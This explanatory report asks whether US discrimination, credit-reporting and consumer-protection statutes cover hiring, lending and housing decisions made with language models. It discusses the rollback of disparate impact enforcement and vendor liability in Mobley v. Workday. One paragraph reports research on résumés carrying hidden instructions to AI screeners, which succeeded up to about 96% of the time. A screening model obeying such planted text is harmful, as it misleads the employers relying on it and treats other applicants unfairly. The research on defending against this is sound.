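# Can existing anti-discrimination and consumer law govern decisions made with language models?

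## Which laws apply when a language model helps decide?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers written instructions. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are general-purpose and were not built to pick employees or borrowers. Employers, lenders and landlords still use them to screen applicants, often through a product sold by a separate software company. A single rejection can therefore involve up to three companies: a model provider that trains the model, a vendor that builds a screening product on it, and a deployer (the employer, lender or landlord) that uses the product on applicants.

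Some United States statutes forbid discrimination, some require a business to tell people why it turned them down or what information it used, and others ban deceptive or unfair treatment of consumers. Congress enacted the core federal provisions between 1938 and 1990, so none of them mentions language models, but their wording usually covers decisions made with one. Proving a violation is much harder than showing that a statute applies, because a rejected applicant rarely sees how the tool worked.

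### How a language model enters a decision

The most direct use is scoring or ranking people. To screen a job applicant, for example, someone writes a prompt (the instructions and data that the model receives for one task) containing the job requirements, the screening rules and the text of a résumé, and the model returns a judgment. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested this kind of screening with four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, asking for judgments in six formats, including a shortlist decision, a numerical score and a comparison of two candidates. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass/fail answers did, and when the models compared two candidates, the order of the résumés affected which one they selected.

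A model can also summarise a file for a person who then decides. Billingsley (2026), the head of risk supervision at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), told Congress in *Innovation at the Speed of Markets* that banks are testing and adopting generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code, including language models) to summarise loan applicants' financial information. The loan officer still makes the decision, but an officer who reads only the summary won't see any information it left out.

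In a third arrangement, the model extracts facts for another program to use. Hiring tools pull skills and job histories out of résumés so that matching software can compare them with a vacancy. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a related system for banks, which extracts rules from internal lending policies and checks loan files against them for exceptions, missing information and possible violations. If the model misreads an applicant's income, the next program uses the wrong figure.

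Finally, the model can run as an agent, meaning the software carries out steps itself and may advance or reject an applicant before a person reviews the application. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports on a 2026 survey by Resume Genius, a résumé company, in which 6% of hiring managers said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Another 19% said that AI screened out some candidates under rules that people had set.

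### What sets it apart from a credit score

Lenders have long used computers to score people, and a conventional scoring model is easier to examine than a language model. In its simplest form, it takes a fixed list of inputs, such as payment history and existing debt, multiplies each by a weight that statisticians estimated from data on past borrowers, and adds the results. The same record always gets the same score.

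A language model accepts free text as input. *LendNova* (2026), for instance, presents a credit-risk system that works directly on the raw text of credit bureau records, while older models need people to choose and define the inputs first. The language model receives more information, but nobody has listed in advance which details may count, and a résumé is full of hints about age, sex and origin. Some applicants also hide instructions to the screening software in their résumés, and in tests by Roy and colleagues these succeeded up to about 96% of the time. Clear permission rules and a marked boundary between résumé text and instructions could bring the rate below 6%.

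Deployers also write their own instructions. Two employers that license the same model can rank the same résumés differently because their prompts differ, so an employer can learn little about its own screener from the provider's tests of the model.

A language model's results can also be unstable. The model usually builds its answer by drawing each next word from a set of probabilities, so the same résumé can score 7 in the morning and 8 in the afternoon unless the deployer restricts that randomness. Providers also replace their models often. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* (2026) reports that tools like ChatGPT and Claude are updated months, rather than years, apart. A statistical test run in March may not describe the tool that rejected an applicant in June, which is a problem for both plaintiffs and careful employers.

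### How many employers and lenders use them

Figures on language models alone are scarce, since most surveys ask about "AI" in general. The most reliable figures for employers come from a December 2025 survey by SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, of its research panel. About 39% of respondents said that their HR departments used AI, and 27% said that their departments used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it somewhere in HR. Software sellers report higher figures. In Hirevue's *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026), 85% of HR departments use generative AI or plan to this year, but that figure includes departments that have not yet started, and Hirevue sells hiring software.

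Lenders have moved more slowly on the credit decision itself. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found financial firms using generative AI only in limited cases, mostly to make staff more productive. Adoption has since grown. *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of the financial firms surveyed worldwide were adopting generative AI, and that 54% were at least piloting some form of AI in credit risk modelling. About two-thirds did not monitor their AI for bias. That sample extends well beyond US lenders, for whom the nearest figure comes from a survey of 106 banks, credit unions and finance companies that Zest AI, a seller of lending software, publicised in 2025. It found that 67% had a generative AI strategy or expected one by 2026, though a strategy may cover only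 a chatbot for staff. None of these surveys covers landlords.

### The statutes

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers unions, employment agencies and employers with at least 15 employees. Before suing, a rejected applicant must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), normally within 180 days, or 300 in states that have their own agency for such claims. The EEOC can also sue private employers itself.

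The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects workers aged 40 and over and covers employers with 20 or more employees. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) has the same 15-employee threshold as Title VII. It restricts tests that screen out disabled people and requires reasonable accommodation, which could mean offering a deaf applicant another way to take an automated interview. Under both acts, applicants go to the EEOC first and can then sue on their own.

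The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers most rentals, home sales and home loans, with an exception for some small owner-occupied buildings. It bars discrimination based on the traits in Title VII, plus disability and familial status, which mainly protects families with children. People can complain to the Department of Housing and Urban Development or sue directly, and the Justice Department can sue over a pattern of violations.

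The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers credit of every kind. It bars creditors from discriminating in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance income or has exercised consumer credit rights. Regulation B, its implementing rule, sets out what creditors must do. Both applicants and the government can sue. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has primary enforcement authority over banks with more than $10 billion in assets, while smaller banks mostly answer to their own supervisors.

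The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) regulates consumer reports rather than discrimination. In these reports, a third party assembles or evaluates information about a person for decisions on credit, work, insurance, tenancy or similar matters. Companies that produce them must take reasonable steps to keep them accurate, and a business that turns someone down because of a report must notify that person. Individuals can sue over violations of many FCRA duties, but most courts hold that only public agencies can enforce the general notice duty.

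Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against most businesses, and bank regulators enforce it against banks. Private parties cannot sue under it.

Existing state laws can often govern decisions made with language models. Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP), and most let consumers sue. State discrimination laws may also cover smaller firms than federal law does; California's employment statute applies to employers with at least five employees. Lawyers have also used less obvious laws. In *Baker v. CVS Health*, an applicant alleged that an AI video interview worked as a lie detector, which Massachusetts law forbids in hiring. The claim survived a motion to dismiss and later settled (Creel and Rynarzewska, *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are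 More Dangerous to Employers*).

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when an employer instructs a model to mark down applicants over 55. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification, and the plaintiff need not show intent. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for transfers to better jobs. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* (Manasturean) explains that the Court found no intent to discriminate, but the requirements kept most Black employees out of those jobs.

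A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps. First, the applicant identifies a specific practice and shows, usually with statistics, that it has a significantly disproportionate effect on a protected group. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that would serve the employer about as well with a smaller disparity.

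Other statutes change these steps. For example, an employer facing an age claim need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Most complaints about language models fit disparate impact better than disparate treatment, since few deployers write a forbidden trait into a prompt.

### Statutes, regulations, guidance and rulings

Much of the dispute over AI and discrimination depends on what kind of legal text someone is citing. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a statute passed by Congress, entitles an applicant who is refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which agencies write under authority from Congress and which also binds lenders, adds that the statement must give the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply reply that the applicant missed a qualifying score. Courts decide what both texts mean when parties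 disagree.

Guidance is an agency's published reading of a law. For example, the CFPB concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders may not use an algorithm so opaque that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusing someone. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the statute and Regulation B still require lenders to give reasons, and a court could reach the same conclusion from those texts alone.

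Regulators can also leave a technology out of their guidance without exempting it from the law. When the federal bank regulators revised their guidance on managing models in April 2026, they excluded generative AI and agents as too new and fast-changing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that also says the guidance sets no enforceable standards. ECOA still applies when a bank uses a language model to refuse loans, even though the guidance doesn't cover that use.

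A court's rulings bind only within its territory. In March 2026 the California federal court hearing *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over hiring software, rejected the argument that the ADEA does not cover job applicants. The federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta had earlier held that outside applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA, and the trial courts beneath them must follow those decisions. An executive order can instruct agencies but cannot amend a statute. President Trump's order of April 2025 told agencies to deprioritise disparate impact enforcement, but as Creel and Rynarzewska point out, it does not affect private suits under Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA.

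### One model, two screeners

Suppose an employer scores résumés and a bank scores loan applications with products built on the same language model, and both reject the same 58-year-old woman. Title VII and the ADA apply to the employer's hiring practices whether a manager or a program sorts the applicants, and ECOA applies to every aspect of the bank's credit transactions. None of these statutes contains an exemption for software. Federal financial regulators told GAO that existing law generally applies whether or not a firm uses AI, according to Orrick's *GAO report focuses on AI use in financial services* (2025), a law firm's summary.

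In May 2026 a federal judge in New York also rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT, rather than the government, was responsible for cancelling research grants on the basis of viewpoint. The ruling came in a constitutional case and does not bind courts in employment suits, but an employer who blames the software would be making much the same argument.

The woman is entitled to know more about the bank's rejection than about the employer's. The bank must give her its specific principal reasons or tell her how to get them, and she can dispute any that are wrong. Federal discrimination law forbids the employer to reject her for certain reasons, but does not require it to state its reasons. If she sues the employer, she can demand documents, but she needs some grounds for suspicion to get that far.

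The Fair Credit Reporting Act might also protect a job applicant. If a vendor's score counts as a consumer report, the employer must send her a copy before rejecting her because of it. Job applicants suing Eightfold AI, a hiring-software company, are asking a court to apply the act to such scoring tools.

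## Is disparate impact still against the law?

Most legal challenges to these tools depend on disparate impact, a doctrine the federal government has been trying to abandon since April 2025. As of December 2026 it still applies to hiring, because Congress wrote it into Title VII, and to housing, because the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act includes it. Whether it still applies to credit is in doubt, because the CFPB rewrote its regulation in 2026 to exclude it and two lawsuits seek to overturn the change. Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases, which leaves most enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states.

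### Employment

The 1964 text of Title VII does not mention disparate impact, but one provision forbids employers to classify workers or applicants in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of race, sex or another listed trait. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court concluded that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices as well as employers' motives.

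In 1989 the Court made such claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio*, a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were non-white and most other staff were white. The Court ruled that the workers could not rely on this imbalance alone and had to show which hiring practice had caused it. The employer then needed only to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the workers had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate.

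Congress reversed the ruling on business reasons in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The employer must now persuade the court that its practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify a particular practice. Disparate impact in employment has been written into statute for 35 years.

The ADA also has explicit wording on disparate impact. The ADEA does not, but the Supreme Court allowed employees to bring disparate impact claims under it in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). Courts remain split on whether job applicants can bring them.

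### Housing

The Fair Housing Act does not mention disparate impact, but the Supreme Court held by five votes to four in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the act allows disparate-impact claims. A Dallas nonprofit had accused a Texas agency of steering tax credits for low-income housing into mostly Black neighbourhoods and away from white suburbs. The majority relied on the act's wording and purpose, on its interpretation of similar statutes, and on the fact that Congress had amended the act after every federal appeals court to consider the issue had accepted such claims.

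The Court also set limits. A plaintiff must show both a statistical disparity and that the defendant's policy caused it, and defendants must be allowed to explain the valid interests that their policies serve. When the case returned to the trial court, the nonprofit lost because it had not tied the disparity to a specific policy.

### Credit

Disparate impact has the weakest legal support in credit. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed traits, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that phrase covers unintended effects. For almost 50 years the clearest authority for disparate impact in credit was Regulation B. From 1977 it stated that Congress had intended creditors to face an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*, citing congressional committee reports.

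The CFPB removed that passage in a rule published on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21. Regulation B now states that the act does not provide for the effects test. The CFPB's official commentary adds that a neutral criterion is unlawful only when a creditor designs or applies it as a stand-in for a protected trait, intending to help or harm people with that trait. On this reading, a lender would not violate ECOA if its language model marked down applicants from certain neighbourhoods and nobody intended a racial effect. The CFPB did not change the duty to give reasons for a refusal.

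The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that now represents plaintiffs against the rule, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It cites the committee reports, a 1994 joint statement in which federal agencies accepted disparate impact claims, and the fact that Congress repeatedly amended ECOA without objecting to the effects test. This is a good argument, since the Supreme Court gave weight to similar history in *Inclusive Communities*.

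The argument from the wording is harder. In that case the Court said that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act contain such phrases, but ECOA's main prohibition does not. A court could reasonably rule either way. The outcome matters less for mortgage applicants, because the Fair Housing Act covers home loans, but people seeking car loans, credit cards or personal loans depend on ECOA or state law.

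### State law

States can recognise disparate impact whatever federal agencies decide. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, though not all of them clearly cover unintended effects. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026.

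New Jersey went further in December 2025, when its Division on Civil Rights adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rule covers employment, housing and lending, among other areas, and lists automated hiring tools among the practices that can break the law. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group for home lenders, has sued to challenge the rule, but the statute would remain in force even if the association won.

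### The federal retreat

Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, lowered the priority of disparate impact cases and made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." It also ordered a review of the regulations behind that liability and directed the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws. The stated reason was that the doctrine creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination whenever groups have different outcomes.

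In September 2025 the EEOC ordered its staff to close pending charges that relied on disparate impact. Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, sued over the order. She had complained that delivery schedules left drivers no time to find a toilet, and that this burdened women more than men. A federal judge dismissed *Cross v. EEOC* for lack of standing, meaning she had not shown an injury that a ruling in her favor could remedy. The dismissal leaves open whether the EEOC may refuse to pursue a whole category of charges.

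Workers whose charges the EEOC closes can still sue their employers, but they lose a free investigation. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit, but a rejected applicant who suspects that a screening model is discriminatory cannot.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) also told its staff that September to put intentional discrimination first, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact provisions for organisations that receive federal money. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to repeal the regulation that sets out who must prove what in a disparate impact case about housing.

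HUD issued that regulation in 2013, narrowed it in 2020 and restored it in 2023, after a court had blocked the narrower version. It now argues that courts should interpret the act themselves, since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. HUD says repeal would not change anyone's rights or obligations. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* agrees that the legal protection would survive, but expects it to be harder for tenants to enforce because they would have to argue over the test in each court. As of early December 2026, HUD does not appear to have completed the repeal.

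Two employment measures followed the CFPB's April rule. On June 4 the EEOC issued an enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination over disparate impact. Five days later the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law means, concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the opinion carried out the executive order. In August the FTC also gave up disparate impact cases, as reported in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

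The opinion mainly targeted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Their four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that flags a practice when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Under the guidelines, employers should also keep records of how their selection methods affect applicants of each race, sex and ethnic group, and validate any method that has a disparate impact.

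The EEOC put repeal of the guidelines on its 2026 regulatory agenda and sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines stay in place until the EEOC publishes a final decision. If the EEOC repeals them, losing the record-keeping standard may matter more for language models than losing the four-fifths rule, because anyone can still calculate the ratio without the rule, but only if the employer has kept the numbers.

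The EEOC is discarding other tools as well. In July it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual workforce reports that it has required from larger companies since 1966 and has used to choose investigations (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The reports show who works at a company, not who applied, so they could not have revealed on their own that a model was rejecting people unfairly. In October the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance warning employers that blanket bans on applicants with criminal records could have an unlawful disparate impact (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

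### The argument that liability for effects is unconstitutional

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) gives the fullest statement of the government's position. It starts from the premise that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. It argues that the government may not discriminate by race or push private companies to do so.

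The Office argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to consider race in hiring. It draws on *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (Heriot, 2020), which contends that almost every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. An employer who wants to avoid lawsuits would then have to watch the racial results of its hiring and adjust its methods until the results looked safe.

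The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself illegal discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. Justice Scalia wrote separately that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact law was constitutional.

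To avoid that conflict, the Office reads Title VII as using disparate impact only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It borrows this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

In lawsuits, employers would then need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, and tests and other selection procedures would start with a presumption in their favour. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity. They would also have to identify an alternative that works just as well at no greater cost, and would lose if its cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable.

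Under these rules, an employer could probably defend a résumé-scoring model by showing that sorting résumés against job requirements saves time. It would not need evidence that high scorers become better employees.

This reasoning also creates legal risk for employers that try to fix a biased model. The Office argues that even a neutral step counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer that rewrote its prompt because the model was rejecting too many Black applicants might then face a claim from white applicants. *Ricci* does not go that far, since the Court said that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

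### Replies from the 1991 text

The Office's reading is hard to reconcile with what Congress wrote in 1991. The act allows extra damages for intentional discrimination but, in the same sentence, excludes practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact, so Congress evidently saw these as two different wrongs. *Griggs* also supports this distinction, since the Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect, so there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That may be true, but the Court did not base its decision on that risk.

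The Office's version of the defence is also looser than the statutory one. Congress required a practice to be job-related "for the position in question", whereas the Office would accept any practice that helps a valid business purpose. The Office notes that courts have sometimes read "necessary" to mean merely useful or convenient. But Congress said it was codifying business necessity as the Supreme Court had described it before *Wards Cove*, and even in *Wards Cove* the Court said that an insubstantial justification would not be enough. The Office's test may therefore be easier on employers than *Wards Cove*, which Congress overturned because it was too easy on them.

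The statute is also more specific about alternatives and causation. Congress defined "alternative employment practice" by the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. Yet the Office quotes *Wards Cove* for its requirement that an alternative be equally effective and no more costly, though it also cites a 1988 opinion, which is a better source. On causation, the Office does not mention an exception that lets plaintiffs challenge a whole decision process when they cannot separate its parts. That exception could matter a great deal when a language model weighs an entire résumé at once.

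The worry that disparate impact liability leads to quotas is serious, and the Supreme Court has expressed it more than once. Congress tried to address it by stating in Title VII that employers need not give preferences to correct an imbalance, and by forbidding them in the 1991 act to adjust test scores by race. Under *Ricci*, employers who overreact to a disparity can be liable for intentional discrimination. A disparity alone also does not create the nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination that the executive order describes, because the plaintiff must still tie it to a practice and the employer can justify the practice.

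Judges may reinterpret a statute to avoid a constitutional problem only if its words allow the new meaning. The 1991 text leaves little room for that, so a court that agreed with the Office about the Constitution might have to strike the provision down instead of narrowing it. The opinion is more persuasive as a prediction of how the Supreme Court would rule. Several justices have expressed doubts about race-conscious law, and *Callais* shows that a majority is willing to rework a decades-old test for discriminatory results.

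### What the opinion binds

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it. The opinion is not a court ruling or a law, and judges do not have to defer to it. Workers can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII. The opinion expressly excludes age discrimination and does not discuss disability law. It accepts that statistics can help prove a pattern of intentional discrimination.

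The Justice Department's guidance will have its influence through the courts. Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that employers' lawyers will use the department's arguments against disparate impact claims. If even one federal appeals court accepted those arguments, the law would change in that court's circuit, and the Supreme Court might take up the question.

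On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a related case, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), which challenges a neutral school admissions policy. The question is whether challengers who allege racial discrimination must show that the targeted group did worse overall than its share of applicants would predict. The school board's brief is due on January 19, 2027. The case concerns how people prove intentional discrimination, not whether Title VII may impose liability for unintended effects, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that it could affect employment law.

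### Who still enforces it

Enforcing disparate impact under federal law now falls mostly to private plaintiffs, and Title VII offers them limited remedies. An applicant who wins can usually obtain back pay, a court order and lawyers' fees, but not damages for distress or punitive damages, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 excludes disparate impact claims from both. Lawyers will seldom spend heavily on statistical experts for one rejected applicant with a few months of lost wages, so large group actions are more likely. The Fair Housing Act, by contrast, allows both actual and punitive damages.

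State officials are the other main enforcers. On September 17, 2026, fourteen attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections in employment, housing and lending remain enforceable and that their offices will keep enforcing them (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026). Applicants in other states may have a state statute that covers disparate impact but no state agency eager to enforce it.

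In credit, the immediate dispute is over the CFPB's new rule under Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued the bureau in federal court in Washington, DC, in May 2026. It argues that the rule contradicts ECOA, that the CFPB did not properly weigh costs or answer public comments, and that the bureau's acting director lacked authority to issue it. The CFPB received more than 60,000 comments in a 32-day comment period and adopted its proposal without substantial change. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds.

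The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit on October 29, in federal court in Massachusetts. It also challenges the CFPB's new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and its weaker ban on discouraging people from applying, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

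A borrower does not have to wait for either case to end. *Loper Bright* applies to the CFPB's new reading just as HUD says it applies to the old housing rule, so a judge can decide independently what ECOA means. But ECOA protects creditors that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that uses a model with a disparate impact while the new Regulation B is in force could raise that defence, but it is unclear whether a court would accept it.

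## Who is liable when a vendor's model screens people out?

Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases, so a rejected applicant who suspects the software discriminated must decide whom to sue. The employer, lender or landlord is the obvious defendant. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American case on automated hiring, a federal trial court ruled that a software vendor can be liable as well. No court appears to have extended that reasoning to a company that only supplies a general-purpose model. In *Mobley*, the court has so far decided only which claims may go forward, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

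### What Mobley alleged

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it from 2017 onwards and got none of them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes his claims that Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor, and that the insurer Unum rejected him by 1:50 one morning after he applied at 12:55.

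His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so software could infer his race and approximate age. Some employers also required a Workday-branded personality test, and he argues that people with depression tend to do worse on it.

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 without suing any of the employers that had rejected him. Each employer had rejected him only once or a few times, which proves little, but all of them used Workday. The court's orders describe matching and recommendation software, not language models. The reasoning should still apply to a vendor that builds on a language model, because the judge considered the task employers had delegated rather than the technique used to perform it.

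### An agent, but not an employment agency

Title VII, the ADA and the ADEA all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that this phrase only makes employers liable for what their agents do. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin disagreed, holding that a vendor can itself be liable when employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Appeals courts elsewhere had taken the same view of human agents. In 1982, for example, a company that ran a pension plan was held liable under Title VII for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women.

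Workday relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that individual supervisors are not liable under these statutes. Judge Lin answered that Congress had wanted to spare people and firms with limited resources, which does not describe Workday. Employers also control their supervisors closely, so suing the employer is enough to correct a supervisor, but Workday's customers allegedly lacked that control over its algorithms.

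At the hearing, the judge asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool do not know it does this. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. If vendors were exempt too, the judge wrote, it seemed that nobody would be liable.

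The ruling distinguishes Workday, whose tools allegedly took part in deciding who advanced, from other companies whose software a recruiter uses. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company is not its agent, and neither is the email provider that delivers the rejections.

Mobley lost on two other points. The statutes also cover employment agencies, which regularly "procure" workers for employers, but Judge Lin found that Workday wasn't one. She read "procure" as finding candidates, and Workday's software only screened Mobley after he had found the vacancies himself and applied. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. The disparate impact claims survived, but at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations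 are true and asks only whether they make a plausible case.

### How firm is the agent theory?

The EEOC supported Mobley's position in 2024, but the administration has since withdrawn the agency's guidance on AI in hiring. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the withdrawal changes little, because the agent theory rests on the statute's wording. Congress did not define "agent", and the Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992) that an undefined term with a settled common-law meaning keeps that meaning. *Loper Bright*, which required judges to interpret statutes for themselves, would therefore help the theory.

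The common-law meaning of "agent" is also difficult to apply, because an agent acts on someone else's behalf and subject to that person's control, and an employer usually cannot see how a vendor's model reaches its scores. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. Employers can switch features off, reconfigure them, override a result or cancel the contract.

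That answer is reasonable, but it is in tension with the 2024 ruling, in which Judge Lin distinguished *Miller* partly because Workday's customers did not tightly control it. Both points can be true, since a right to step in is compatible with little day-to-day supervision. Workday could still raise this tension on appeal, and until an appeals court rules, the decision binds no other judge.

Cases are harder when the software only recommends. Chang would ask whether recruiters weigh the recommendation or just approve it. If they almost never depart from it, the vendor is in effect making the decision. This test fits how people use such tools, but it makes a vendor's liability depend on the habits of recruiters it doesn't employ, which will differ from one customer to the next.

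### The age claim goes nationwide

In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley pursue his age claim on behalf of a nationwide collective, a group that people must choose to join under the ADEA. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers applicants aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". That means Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and the result was not a recommendation to hire and was either sent to the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

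Workday objected that it does not recommend candidates. But its Candidate Skills Match feature compares a résumé with a job posting and rates the match for the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Judge Lin thought that a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation. Workday also pointed out that each customer chooses whether to turn the feature on, and she replied that the collective included only people who had applied to employers that turned it on. The collective excludes anyone the software rejected purely on criteria the employer had picked, as in the spreadsheet example.

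Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software. Commentators often cite this figure as the size of the case, but the judge called it rough, and it counts applications rather than people. The certification was preliminary, required a low standard of proof, and only allowed the court to notify possible members. In July 2025 the judge expanded the case to include two features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch shows recruiters past applicants.

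### Does the age act protect applicants from disparate impact?

The collective action depends on a disputed sentence in the ADEA. Disparate impact claims rest on the provision that forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of age. The provision before it plainly forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone because of age, but it covers intentional discrimination.

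The Seventh Circuit in Chicago held that the disparate-impact provision of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects only people who already work for the employer. The case, *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), was brought by a 58-year-old lawyer who challenged a job advertisement that asked for no more than seven years' experience. The Eleventh Circuit in Atlanta had reached the same result in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016). The provision refers to "his employees" and to harm to a person's "status as an employee", which an applicant doesn't have. Congress added applicants to the matching provision of Title VII in 1972 but never added them to the ADEA provision.

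The federal trial court in San Francisco had taken the opposite view in *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2017). The provision protects "any individual", a broader term than "employee". The Supreme Court had interpreted almost identical wording in *Griggs* before the 1972 amendment, and courts later applied *Griggs* to hiring tests. On the Chicago court's reading, a company could use an age-biased test to reject older applicants but could not use the same test to decide promotions.

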